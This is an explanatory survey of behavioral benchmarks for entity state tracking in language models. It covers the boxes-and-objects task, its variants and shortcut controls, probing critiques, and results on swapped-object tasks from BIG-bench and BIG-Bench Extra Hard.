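# Behavioral benchmarks for entity state tracking in language models

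## What is entity state tracking, and what does a test of it look like?

Entity state tracking means working out what is true of each person, object or container after a text describes a series of changes. If a key in a story starts in a drawer and someone later carries it to a box, a reader who tracks the key knows that it is no longer in the drawer, even though the story doesn't state this. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of test items with known answers, to test whether a model can track entities as the reader does. A behavioral benchmark uses only the model's answers as evidence and does not examine the computation inside the model.

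In linguistics, the formal study of entity state tracking is called dynamic semantics. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) call tracking a key prerequisite to understanding discourse, meaning connected text or conversation. Their example is a recipe with a step for mixing eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder into a batter, followed by a warning against lumps of flour in the final batter. To make sense of the warning, a reader has to know that the flour is now in the batter.

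People who build AI systems have more practical reasons to care about entity state tracking. The value of a variable late in a program depends on every earlier line that changed it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, mention an assistant that has to follow a user's constraints across a conversation, and Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, add planning. A model doing a long job with software tools also has to know which files it has already moved or deleted, because a mistake spoils the steps that follow.

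### Entities, states and operations

Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, defines an entity as any individual, location, organization or object that the text mentions. Variables in a program count as entities too in the tests that use code. The state of an entity is the collection of its attributes and their values. Toshniwal's example is a plot summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Frodo is in the Shire, owns the Ring and is a hobbit. The first two facts can change as the story goes on; the third can't. He writes the task as a function,

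$$f(e, a, \{s_1, \dots, s_t\}) = v,$$

where $e$ is an entity, $a$ is one of its attributes, $s_1$ to $s_t$ are the sentences so far, and $v$ is the value of the attribute at that point. Most benchmarks keep just one attribute, such as where an object is or what a box contains.

An operation is one described change: putting, removing, moving, swapping or reassigning. The target is the entity that the final question is about. If $S_0$ is the initial state of the little world and $o_1$ to $o_n$ are the operations, the final state is

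$$S_n = o_n(\dots o_2(o_1(S_0))\dots).$$

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also treats a text as a sequence of updates that each move the system from one state to the next. The order of the updates can matter. For example, a program that sets x to 4 and then to 2 leaves x at 2, but reversing the two lines leaves it at 4.

### Coreference and binding

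Entity state tracking is easy to confuse with coreference resolution, which means deciding which phrases name the same thing. In Toshniwal's passage, "Frodo Baggins", "his cousin and heir" and one particular "him" all refer to a single hobbit. A reader can resolve all of these correctly and still not know who has the Ring at the end. In Kim and Schuster's recipe, recognising that "a light batter" and "the final batter" refer to the same mixture is coreference, and knowing that it now contains the eggs is tracking. Ordinary prose mixes the two, because a reader has to work out who "him" is before using a sentence about "him" to update Frodo's state. Test designers mostly avoid this difficulty by repeating a fixed name, such as "Box 2", every time.

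Binding, which means linking an entity to its stated attribute when nothing changes afterwards, is closer to tracking and has a large literature. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) use a green square and a blue circle, and the model must keep each color with its own shape. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the sentence "Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?" Ravulapalli and Chadha give a model a long list of such pairs, then filler text, then a question about one pair. The list may be hard to remember, but it always contains the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha state that their experiments do not measure updates.

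A single change is enough to make the lookup give the wrong answer. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) gives an example in which boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, respectively. The text then swaps the contents of R and S, and the question is what Box R contains. Looking up Box R gives the rabbit, but the right answer is the sock, even though no sentence in the text puts the sock in Box R.

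Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, treat binding as a prerequisite of tracking, which seems right. So a model that fails a tracking item may have failed at binding, or may not have understood the wording. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, therefore include questions with no updates and take success on them as a sign that the model understood the task.

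### The three parts of a test item

Every test of this kind has an initial state, a series of operations and a question. Kim and Schuster's example starts with the book in Box 1, the apple in Box 2 and the brain in Box 4. Three operations follow, and the model then has to complete the sentence "Box 2 contains". The initial description doesn't mention Box 5, so it is assumed to be empty in the table below.

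| Point in the text | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | book | apple | brain | empty |
| The book moves to Box 2 | empty | apple, book | brain | empty |
| The bell goes into Box 4 | empty | apple, book | brain, bell | empty |
| The bell and the brain move to Box 5 | empty | apple, book | empty | bell, brain |

The correct completion is "the apple and the book". The text contains three operations, but only the first affects Box 2, the target. A move counts as an operation on both the box that loses the object and the box that gains it. If the question were about Box 4, there would be two operations on the target, and the answer would be that the box is empty. The sentence that empties Box 4 doesn't name it, so a solver has to remember that the bell and the brain were in it.

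The total number of operations soon exceeds the number that affect the target box, and published results use both counts. Rezaee and colleagues plot accuracy against total operations, which they call depth. Kim and Schuster plot it against operations on the target, because the task gets harder as more operations affect a box and because items with few such operations far outnumber items with many. Kim and colleagues split their results the same way to separate out trivial cases, where no operation affects the target box and a model can copy the answer from the initial description. If the example also had a Box 3 containing a coin, and none of the three operations affected that box, a model that ignored all three would still answer correctly.

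The number of people or boxes also matters, because it affects how often each one changes. Ten swaps among three people change what someone holds 20 times, or nearly seven times per person on average. In Kim and Schuster's full test, which has seven boxes, ten operations change a box's contents at most 20 times, or fewer than three times per box on average. Curves that plot accuracy against the number of operations are therefore not directly comparable between the two settings.

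Counting operations on the target also has a weakness, because one operation can require more work in one test than in another. Suppose Ann holds an apple, Bob holds a banana and Carol holds nothing. Ann and Bob swap, and then Ann and Carol swap. Carol now has the banana. Only the second swap involved her, but the answer also depends on the first. In the box example, by contrast, a solver can answer the question about Box 2 using only the two sentences that mention it.

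### How a model takes the test

A base model is trained only to predict text. It continues whatever it receives, so an unfinished sentence such as "Box 2 contains" suits it better than a direct question. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by further training a base model to follow requests and answer questions. Kim and colleagues use the broader term "alignment tuning", which also covers training on human feedback.

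Researchers often put solved examples in the prompt, which is the text that a model receives. Kim and colleagues use two examples, one with no operations and one with six, and both answers list the contents of all seven boxes. Such examples show the model the expected format without changing its parameters. Finetuning does change the parameters, because it trains the model further on many items of the task. A good score after finetuning shows that the model can learn the task, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could already do it.

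There are also two ways of getting an answer. In explicit testing the model generates one. In implicit testing researchers supply candidate answers and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, do both, with short stories about someone tidying a room. In one explicit item Lila puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to a drawer, and the model has to finish the sentence "The bookmark is in the ..." with a single word. In one implicit item Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves it to a box. One continuation has her later pick up the wallet from the box, and the other has her pick it up from the bag. For a continuation made of the words $w_1$ to $w_k$, the score is

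$$\log P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(w_i \mid \text{story}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

and the item counts as correct if the true continuation gets the higher score.

The case for implicit testing comes from developmental psychology, where children often fail a task because of a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that the same thing happens to weaker models when they have to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore test base models mainly by the implicit method. But random guessing gets half of all two-way choices right on average. The continuations in the wallet item also say where Emma puts the wallet next, the bag in one and the basket in the other, so the score reflects any preference the model has between those endings as well as its grasp of where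 the wallet was.

In explicit tests, researchers can also let the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. The model can use the written steps to record the state after each operation. Rezaee and colleagues run each task with and without this reasoning. In the version with reasoning, the prompt asks for it and the solved example contains some.

Scoring is usually strict. Kim and Schuster use a form of exact-match scoring, in which an answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. The objects can be in any order, and the word "the" is optional. In the worked example, "book, apple" is correct, but "the apple" gets no credit because it leaves out the book.

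A score means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. When Rezaee and colleagues offer three possible objects, chance is one in three, and when the options are "left" and "right" it is one in two. For open answers, chance depends on how much the guesser knows. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test, a blind guess from the whole pool of answers would be right 4% of the time, but a guess from the five answers in a list of five pairs would be right 20% of the time. Kim and Schuster use a still stronger guesser, which chooses at most three objects from those that share a clause with the target box. For Box 2 in the example, only the apple and the book qualify, so there are four possible answers: nothing, the apple, the book, or both.

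Models can also be compared with a stateless baseline, a rule that ignores every operation and answers from the initial description. It would wrongly answer "the apple" for Box 2 but correctly answer "the coin" for Box 3. A model that does no better than this baseline has shown no evidence of state tracking, even if its overall accuracy is high.

### The main families of test

Box tests describe objects being put into numbered boxes, taken out, or moved between boxes, and the model has to identify what a box contains. In swap tests, people trade objects or places in pairs, as in the shuffled-objects task of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Variable tests use program code that gives variables new values or exchanges their values. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) compares this shuffling to the shell game, in which someone slides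 cups around with objects hidden underneath. Story tests, such as Drożdż and Heilbron's, describe several objects being moved in a few sentences of ordinary narrative, and the model has to identify where one of them ended up.

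## How does the boxes-and-objects task work, and how did models do on it?

Kim and Schuster built the boxes task because they doubted the best evidence available in 2023 that language models track entities. That evidence came from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which examined the internal representations of two models, BART and T5, rather than their answers.

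### The problem with the beakers

Alchemy, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues used, consists of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing colored liquids in a row of seven beakers. The researchers added a description of each beaker's starting contents. They finetuned BART and T5 to predict the next instruction, froze the models' parameters and trained a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a fact from the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each word. The probe received the vectors for the words that first described a beaker and had to identify the beaker's contents, such as two units of green, after the latest instruction. It was right for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5.

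Kim and Schuster give an example with three beakers. The first holds one unit of green liquid, the second two units of red, and the third three units of red. The instruction is to pour the last red beaker into beaker 1 and mix. This leaves four units of brown in the first beaker, two of red in the second, and nothing in the third. Only the first beaker requires much tracking. The second never changed, so the initial description gives the answer. The instruction empties the third, so a solver can know it is empty without knowing what it held before.

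Kim and Schuster sorted the whole Alchemy dataset in this way. In 62.7% of the cases, the beaker's state was the same as its initial state. In another 24.9%, the beaker had started with some liquid and ended up empty. Together these trivial cases made up 87.6% of the data, which left 12.4% that required a solver to combine the initial description with later changes. The probe got 86.8% of the trivial cases right but only 3.1% of the others. Weighted by how common they are, the two figures give roughly the accuracy that Li and colleagues had published:

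$$0.876 \times 86.8\% + 0.124 \times 3.1\% \approx 76.4\%.$$

Li and colleagues reported two baselines that show the weakness of the 75% figure. A rule that always predicts no change scores 62.7%, and a probe on a model with random parameters scores 64.9%. They based their argument on the gap of ten points or more between these baselines and the real models. The reanalysis suggests a simple source for much of that gap, since a probe that detects the word "drain" can beat both baselines without combining any information. Li and colleagues also found that the T5 probe got every beaker right at once 14.3% of the time, while the no-change rule never did. Copying the initial description can't explain this result, but the successes could include situations in which someone had only drained a beaker or two.

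Kim and Schuster raise similar objections to the other experiments by Li and colleagues. One used TextWorld, which generates text-based games where a player opens doors and picks up objects. A probe on T5 labeled 96.9% of entities and pairs of entities correctly. However, some facts hold in every game (the chest of drawers is always in the bedroom), and Kim and Schuster got 88.5% just by giving the most common answer from the training data. Their objection is weaker here than for the beakers, because constant facts alone don't explain the probe's accuracy on whole scenes. Li and colleagues report that the probe got every fact about a scene right 53.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the most frequent answers and 9.7% for the no-change rule.

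In the last experiment, Li and colleagues replaced T5's vectors for one beaker with vectors from a text in which someone had drained that beaker. T5 then generated instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, up from 37.9% without the replacement. Kim and Schuster point out that the source text always contained a "drain" instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the word "drain" affects the beaker's vectors, but not that those vectors would also reflect a less obvious change.

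None of this proves that BART and T5 could not track entities. Kim and Schuster say the setup might be at fault. They wanted a test in which a high score would be hard to explain without entity tracking, and they chose to base it on a model's answers.

### Four requirements for a fair test

A reader who can track entities should be able to do so regardless of the text's topic or wording. Kim and Schuster derive four requirements from this idea, each of which rules out a way to score well without tracking entities.

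The first concern is that a model may rely on knowledge from its training text. Eggs often end up in bowls, so a model could finish a recipe correctly without tracking where the eggs are. The states in the test should therefore not follow patterns common in ordinary text. Numbered boxes meet this requirement well, because nothing in a model's training makes it more likely that a brain is in Box 4 than in Box 2.

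A solver should also not be able to infer an entity's state from a single word or phrase. The word "drain" made this possible in Alchemy, so the boxes task has no operation that empties a box regardless of what it holds. A box can still become empty, for example when the text says to remove the paper and the string from Box 3, but a solver can only tell that it is empty by knowing that it held nothing else.

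The remaining two requirements apply whenever a model sees solved examples, either in its prompt or during finetuning. The examples should share few words with the test items, since otherwise a model could learn to associate particular phrases with particular answers. A model should also not be able to succeed by slot-filling, or reusing a remembered answer with new names inserted. To prevent this, Kim and Schuster gave every initial state a signature listing the number of objects in each box. For example, 2111111 means two objects in the first box and one in each of the others. They made sure that no signature occurred in both the training and test items.

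The boxes task also leaves out some demands of the beaker task that are unrelated to tracking. In Alchemy, a model has to add up units of liquid and know that red mixed with green makes brown. In the boxes task, it only has to know which objects are in which box.

### How the items are made

Kim and Schuster describe a world with four settings, $W = (O, n, m, e)$. The objects come from $O$, a list of 100 common nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, such as a book, a rock or a brain. There are $n = 7$ boxes, none of which can hold more than $m = 3$ objects, and a box starts with $e = 2$ objects on average.

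A program then generates 2,200 scenarios. Each has a random initial state and 12 random operations, and the program only chooses operations that are possible at that point, so that the text never removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. Fixed templates turn the states and operations into English. Each scenario gives rise to many questions, because Kim and Schuster ask about every box before the first operation and again after each of the 12. That makes

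$$7 \times (12 + 1) = 91$$

questions per scenario, or 200,200 in total. They set aside 990 scenarios for training, 220 for development and 990 for testing.

The following item from their paper has five operations, two of them on the target:

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Initial state | Box 0: painting. Box 1: bell. Box 2: guitar. Box 3: egg, mirror, sheet. Box 4: chemical. Box 5: disk, wire. Box 6: glass, knife. |
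| Operations | Glass from Box 6 to Box 4. Gift into Box 5. Guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. Milk into Box 4. Mirror and sheet out of Box 3. |
| Question | What does Box 6 contain? |
| Correct answer | The guitar and the knife |

Under the exact-match scoring described earlier, "the knife" and "the glass and the knife" both score zero here. A stateless baseline would give the second answer.

The same item shows why Kim and Schuster's random baseline, which guesses only from objects that share a clause with the target box, is hard to beat. For Box 6 those objects are the glass, the knife and the guitar, which allow eight possible answers. Choosing up to three of the 13 objects in the whole text would allow 378. The baseline already uses the text's links between objects and boxes, so a model has to do more than notice those links to beat it. The baseline gets weaker as more operations affect the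 target box, because each one can add another candidate.

### Three variants and the shortcuts they block

Even in a well-controlled dataset, fixed templates can leave openings. Kim and Schuster therefore built three variants of the task.

AltForms changes the wording and the object names between the solved examples and the test items. In the main dataset, an operation might be "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3". The alternative wording is "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C". Similarly, removing an object becomes taking it out of a container, and putting an object in a box becomes placing it inside a container. The two versions share no words except "the" and "into", so a model that has only learned which phrases go with which answers in the examples can't apply those associations to the test items.

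MoveContents adds an operation that doesn't name the objects it moves. In Kim and Schuster's example, Box 2 contains the tea and Box 6 is empty. One operation moves the contents of Box 2 to Box 6, and a later one moves the letter from Box 0 to Box 6. Box 6 then contains the letter and the tea, but no sentence mentions the tea and Box 6 together. This variant blocks probably the easiest shortcut in the main dataset, which is to collect every object mentioned in a sentence with the target box and leave out those that a later sentence removes. The shortcut works in the main dataset because every operation there names its objects, but it would miss the tea in this example.

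When contents move between boxes, the number of operations on the target box can understate how many a solver must track, as in swap tests. If four operations change Box 2 and a fifth moves its contents to Box 6, only the fifth counts as an operation on Box 6, but a solver needs all five to work out what Box 6 contains.

In AmbiRef, the objects have adjectives, but some operations omit them. In one scenario, Box 0 contains a red guitar, a green flower and a yellow book, Box 2 contains a blue guitar, and Box 6 is empty. One operation moves "the guitar" from Box 2 to Box 6, and a later one moves "the flower" from Box 0 to Box 6. The model has to answer that Box 6 contains the blue guitar and the green flower. Operations omit an adjective only when the source box holds just one object of that kind, so the box's current contents always determine which object is meant. Copying the noun from the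 operation is no longer enough, and copying the first guitar mentioned in the text would wrongly give the red one.

### The first prompting results

In January 2023, Kim and Schuster tested four models on the main dataset without finetuning them. OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci is a base model with 175 billion parameters, trained mostly on ordinary text. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, part of its later GPT-3.5 series, on both text and code, then tuned it using human feedback. The other two models were versions of Flan-T5 with 250 million and 3 billion parameters. Flan-T5 is T5 after additional training on about 1,600 tasks with instructions.

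Each prompt contained an instruction, two solved examples, a new description and the beginning of a sentence for the model to complete. The two GPT models had to list the contents of all seven boxes. The Flan-T5 models often stopped after the first box, so Kim and Schuster asked them about one box at a time. The longer task could have put the GPT models at a disadvantage, but they did worse when Kim and Schuster asked them about single boxes.

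The results are split between boxes whose contents had changed by the end and boxes whose final contents were the same as at the start. This split is informative because a stateless baseline gets every unchanged box right and every changed box wrong. Both Flan-T5 models came close to this pattern, with high accuracy on unchanged boxes and near-zero accuracy on changed ones, which suggests that they were repeating the initial description and ignoring the operations. GPT-3 davinci also mostly repeated the initial description, but less reliably. Its accuracy on unchanged boxes fell steeply as the number of operations on the box increased, even though the original contents were still the right answer.

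Only text-davinci-003 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell with each additional operation on the target box, but after seven operations it still named the exact contents in more than 25% of cases. That is well above chance, since a guesser would by then have many objects to choose from, though the model was wrong most of the time. Kim and Schuster call the ability non-trivial and warn against relying on it in any application where accuracy is critical.

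They then tested text-davinci-003 on the variants, using about 5,000 questions for each to save money. With the AltForms examples in its prompt, the model did slightly worse when more than two operations affected the target, and about the same otherwise. It also did only slightly worse with no solved examples. So the two examples had mainly shown the model the answer format rather than taught it the task.

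MoveContents and AmbiRef were harder. The model beat the baseline when only a few operations affected the target, but its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as that number grew. This is the most useful 2023 prompting result for judging what the model could do. The model's success with few operations shows that it was not relying entirely on objects named next to the target, but its failure with many suggests that its score on the main dataset depended partly on every operation naming its objects explicitly.

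Kim and Schuster added a short comparison with GPT-4, which came out while they were finishing the work. GPT-4 did considerably better than text-davinci-003 on the main dataset, MoveContents and AmbiRef, though its accuracy also fell as the number of operations grew. They drew no conclusion about why it did better, because OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4. They also compared several GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and suspected that training on code explained the differences in performance.

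### What T5 could learn from finetuning

Kim and Schuster wanted to know whether a model much smaller than the GPT models could do the task with direct training. They chose the base version of T5, the model that had performed best in the work by Li and colleagues. They trained it on each training item once, using 90,090 questions with their answers in most experiments.

A model trained and tested on boxes could learn quirks of the dataset, so each of Kim and Schuster's splits makes the test items differ from the training items in a specific way.

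| Split | What differs between training and test | Result for finetuned T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Only the initial states | Near-perfect |
| Vocab | Training uses rare object names, such as "pomelo"; the test uses common ones | Slightly lower |
| NumOps | Training has at most 2 operations; the test has up to 12 | Lower, but above 45% on longer sequences |
| AltForms | The wording and the object names | Much lower, but above the random baseline |
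| AltForms and NumOps together | The wording, the names and the number of operations | No better than the random baseline |
| AmbiRef | Only the initial states; both sets drop some adjectives | Slightly below the base split |
| MoveContents | Only the initial states; both sets include moves that don't name the objects | Slightly below the base split |

The Vocab and NumOps results are the best evidence that T5 learned something more general than a set of templates. It handled the test objects almost as well as familiar ones, even though it had never seen an answer that involved them. After training on sequences of at most two operations, it could often follow sequences several times as long.

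The AltForms results count against a strong reading of this. New wording hurt T5's performance much more than new object names did, although a change of wording makes no difference to where anything is. When the sequences were also longer, T5 no longer showed any measurable skill at the task. T5 seems to have learned to update the boxes from sentences of a certain form, and to do so only weakly when the same events are described in other words. The performance of text-davinci-003 dropped only a little when Kim and Schuster changed the wording of its examples, but the comparison is not quite fair to T5, because its 90,090 training questions may well have tied it to their wording.

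T5 did not reach near-perfect accuracy on AmbiRef and MoveContents, even after training on the same kind of items as those in the test. Almost all of its mistakes came on questions that involved a dropped adjective or an unnamed object, where a sentence makes sense only in light of earlier ones.

As a control, Kim and Schuster also trained T5 from random parameters on the same boxes items. It did far worse and almost always answered that the box was empty. They concluded that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was crucial for T5 to learn the task.

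Later work narrows that conclusion. In *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers only on items from a version of the boxes task. Transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, process text through a stack of layers. The models in this study had two to five layers and at most 16 million parameters. Their task was harder than the original because each scenario had 32 operations instead of 12, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right contents for every box. The two-layer model got 45.1% of the test items fully correct, and the five-layer model got 84.6%.

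So a model can learn the boxes task without pretraining. Kim and Schuster's control may have failed because one pass through the data was not enough for an untrained network, or because T5 has a different architecture from the models that Fagnou and colleagues used. The safer conclusion is that pretraining lets T5 learn the task quickly. Fagnou and colleagues' experiment also shows that a high score after training is weak evidence of general language ability, since their models were trained only on sentences about boxes.

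Fagnou and colleagues suspect that the usual version of the task is too easy, because most sentences name the objects that they move. They made an advanced version in which every move refers only to "the contents" of a box and half of the boxes start out empty, so that each object moves more often. Their ordinary five-layer model nevertheless did better on this version, with 97.0% of answers fully correct, probably because the training data now included many short scenarios along with the long ones. Fagnou and colleagues say that this mixture helped all the models learn faster and more consistently. The difficulty of a version for a trained model evidently depends on the training data as well as on the logic of the items.

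### What Kim and Schuster say the task can't settle

Most people who heard a description of seven boxes and 12 operations would lose track of the contents before the end, so a critic could call the task unfair. Kim and Schuster accept that it exceeds human short-term memory, but reply that a transformer doesn't have to rely on memory in the same way, because it can look back at any word in its input. They think models should be compared with a person who can reread the text after seeing the question. They report that they had no trouble with the task under those conditions, but they didn't test anyone else.

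This reply justifies asking models the question, but it is weaker support for the claim that the task measures what people do when they follow a story, which they normally hear or read once. Drożdż and Heilbron make this criticism, and argue that tracking objects across abstract locations such as "Box 1" is a different activity from ordinary comprehension.

Kim and Schuster worry more about how to interpret the scores. A correct answer requires many abilities besides tracking, including working out a sentence's meaning from its parts. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in how well they handle new combinations of familiar parts. That difference could account for most of the gap between them on the boxes task, and behavioral data alone can't rule this out.

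The results are also limited to English and to items short enough for the model to process at once. They don't show how a model would handle a text too long for that.

### Where the task stands in 2026

In 2026, Tang and colleagues reworded the boxes task for a study of how models process operations internally, and published accuracy figures as background. In the original wording, the description says "Box 1 contains the apple" and the question ends with "Box 1 contains", so a model can match the repeated phrase and copy the word that came after it. Tang and colleagues wrote "The apple is in Box 1" instead, so the question no longer repeats the description's phrasing.

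The stronger model in these figures was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. After two solved examples that listed every box, it answered correctly 91.5% of the time when one operation had affected the target and 55.3% of the time when seven had. The second figure is about twice what text-davinci-003 achieved in 2023. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the later dataset used new wording and its boxes started with about one object each instead of two. Tang and colleagues also ran Llama at reduced numerical precision.

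Changing the prompt affected accuracy as much as adding several operations did, so a low score on this task may reflect the prompt as much as the model. With one operation on the target, the same Llama model scored 28.8% when it simply had to continue the text, 75.2% when the prompt included an instruction, and 91.3% when it included two solved examples. Simple continuation was harder partly because the unfinished sentence ended in "contains the", which leaves no natural way to say that a box is empty. CodeLlama-13B, a smaller model that specializes in code, scored 5.1% in this format and 12.6% when Tang and colleagues left out the empty boxes. With two operations on the target, CodeLlama's accuracy was 12.3% when the examples showed a single box and 37.6% when they showed all seven.

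Tang and colleagues also found a gap in the original dataset that Kim and Schuster's requirements don't cover. The main dataset never has two objects with the same name, so when a pill is removed from Box 0, a model that removes the pill from every box will always be right. They tested for this with 300 items in which Box 0 contains a pill, Box 3 contains a jar and another pill, and the pill in Box 0 is then removed. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the pill from Box 3 in 56% of these items, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. AmbiRef comes closest to covering such cases, since it can have a red guitar in one box and a blue one in another, but the full names still differ.

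These are base models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024, well behind the strongest systems of 2026. Their scores show that the task can still distinguish between models and between prompts, but not how well a current frontier model would do, especially one that writes out its reasoning before answering.

The task is also regularly used to test models trained on relatively little text. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Its standard tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains. The official 2026 evaluation includes Kim and Schuster's task among the tests given to models without further training, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). Scores are low. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*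 (2025), the competition's baseline model scores 28.06 and the best finetuned model scores 36.03, which the paper calls a modest improvement.

Even modest differences of this kind may not mean much, because the BabyLM version relies on implicit testing, and the probabilities of the candidate answers depend partly on how long the answers are and how common their words are. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, scored about 42% before any training, and that their scores dropped as training went on. Items with no operations, which should be the easiest, had the lowest accuracy at every stage of training, and items with five operations had the highest.

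The paper's apparent 17-point gain in tracking early in training arose only because the models concerned were slower to lose their starting score. The paper concludes that entity-tracking scores for models tested in this way are an artifact, and recommends running every test of this type on an untrained model first. Its evidence concerns masked models, so it doesn't invalidate the scores of models that predict text from left to right. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* nevertheless treats its own entity-tracking results as supplementary, partly because they appear noisier than those from other tests.

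## What do swapped-object tasks test, and how do models do on them?

In the boxes task, most operations name the object that moves, but in a swap task they name only who trades with whom. In an example from Rezaee and colleagues, A starts with an apple, B with a banana and C with nothing. C and B swap what they are holding, then A and C swap, then C and A swap. The question is what C holds at the end.

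| Point in the text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | banana | nothing |
| C and B swap | apple | nothing | banana |
| A and C swap | banana | nothing | apple |
| C and A swap | apple | nothing | banana |

C ends up with the banana, but the text mentions the banana in only one sentence, where B has it. The last swap is between C and A, and A started with the apple, so a solver who combined only that swap with the initial description would answer "apple". The right answer depends on what A was holding just before the last swap, which depends on the second swap, whose result depends on the first.

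A solver can go through the swaps in order and update what everyone holds, as in the table, or work backwards from the question. C got their final item from A, who got it from C, who got it from B, who started with the banana. Working backwards requires remembering only one name at a time, but the solver still has to follow the whole chain of swaps.

### The shuffled-objects task in BIG-bench

The best-known swap test is the BIG-bench task "tracking shuffled objects". Most published scores come from the version in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 BIG-bench tasks that Suzgun and colleagues selected in 2022. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they kept only tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. The tasks also needed more than 100 examples and simple scoring.

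Each item introduces a few people, such as Alice, Bob and Claire, and gives each of them something different, such as a colored book or a dance partner. Pairs of people then trade, and the model chooses from a list what one of them has at the end. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes an item with N people as having N objects and N swaps. The task has versions with three, five and seven people, each with 250 questions.

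The larger versions have longer texts and more possible answers, but each person takes part in two swaps on average in all three versions. The number of possible arrangements grows from 6 with three people to 120 with five and 5,040 with seven.

A blind guess is right one time in N. A stateless baseline can do slightly better, because some people end up with what they started with. If every pair is equally likely to trade at each step, the probability that a given person has their original item after $k$ swaps is

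$$P_k = \frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\left(1 - \frac{2}{N-1}\right)^k.$$

With three people, the stateless baseline, which ignores the swaps, is no better than guessing after even one swap. With seven people and seven swaps, it would be right 19.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports some early scores that can be compared with these figures. They cover ChatGPT, an open chatbot called Vicuna, and Lion, a model the work introduces. The prompts were plain questions without solved examples. The table shows percentages, and the stateless column is calculated with the formula above.

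| Version | Chance | Stateless | ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B | Lion-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 3 swaps | 33.3 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 23.2 | 34.4 |
| 5 people, 5 swaps | 20.0 | 22.5 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 24.8 |
| 7 people, 7 swaps | 14.3 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 5.6 | 13.2 |

ChatGPT's scores are about what it would have got by guessing, so they are not evidence of tracking. Vicuna scored below chance, probably because many of its replies didn't contain a usable answer. Lion scored 24.8%, which the paper reports as a 169.6% improvement over Vicuna. With 250 questions, that score is too close to the stateless baseline to show that Lion followed the swaps.

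Writing out reasoning steps improved results on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* recounts Suzgun and colleagues' main finding that Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks when it reasoned this way. That count covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't show how much performance on shuffled objects improved.

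The original task is now too easy to be informative. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, got every question right without being shown any solved examples. They also note that BIG-Bench Hard no longer appeared in evaluation reports for the newest models, because the best of them scored above 90% overall. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses the shuffled-objects questions, but to test methods that detect faulty reasoning.

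### How BIG-Bench Extra Hard rebuilt the task

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new shuffled-objects task has 200 questions and a chance level of 14.3%, which corresponds to seven possible answers. The basic operation is still a trade between two people, but two changes to the text make the task harder.

One change is to add many pairs of swaps that cancel out, such as two people trading books and then immediately trading them back. The last two swaps in the example at the start of this section are such a pair. Without them, only the trade between C and B is left, and C has the banana. The new task has so many of these pairs that following the text swap by swap takes a very long time.

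The other change, made in some of the questions, is to name certain swaps and refer back to them later. In the sample question from Kazemi and colleagues, seven people switch partners repeatedly at a square dance. The question labels a switch between Fred and Claire "Action 1" and later uses only that label when the switch is repeated. To know who is switching, a model has to find or remember the definition from much earlier in the text.

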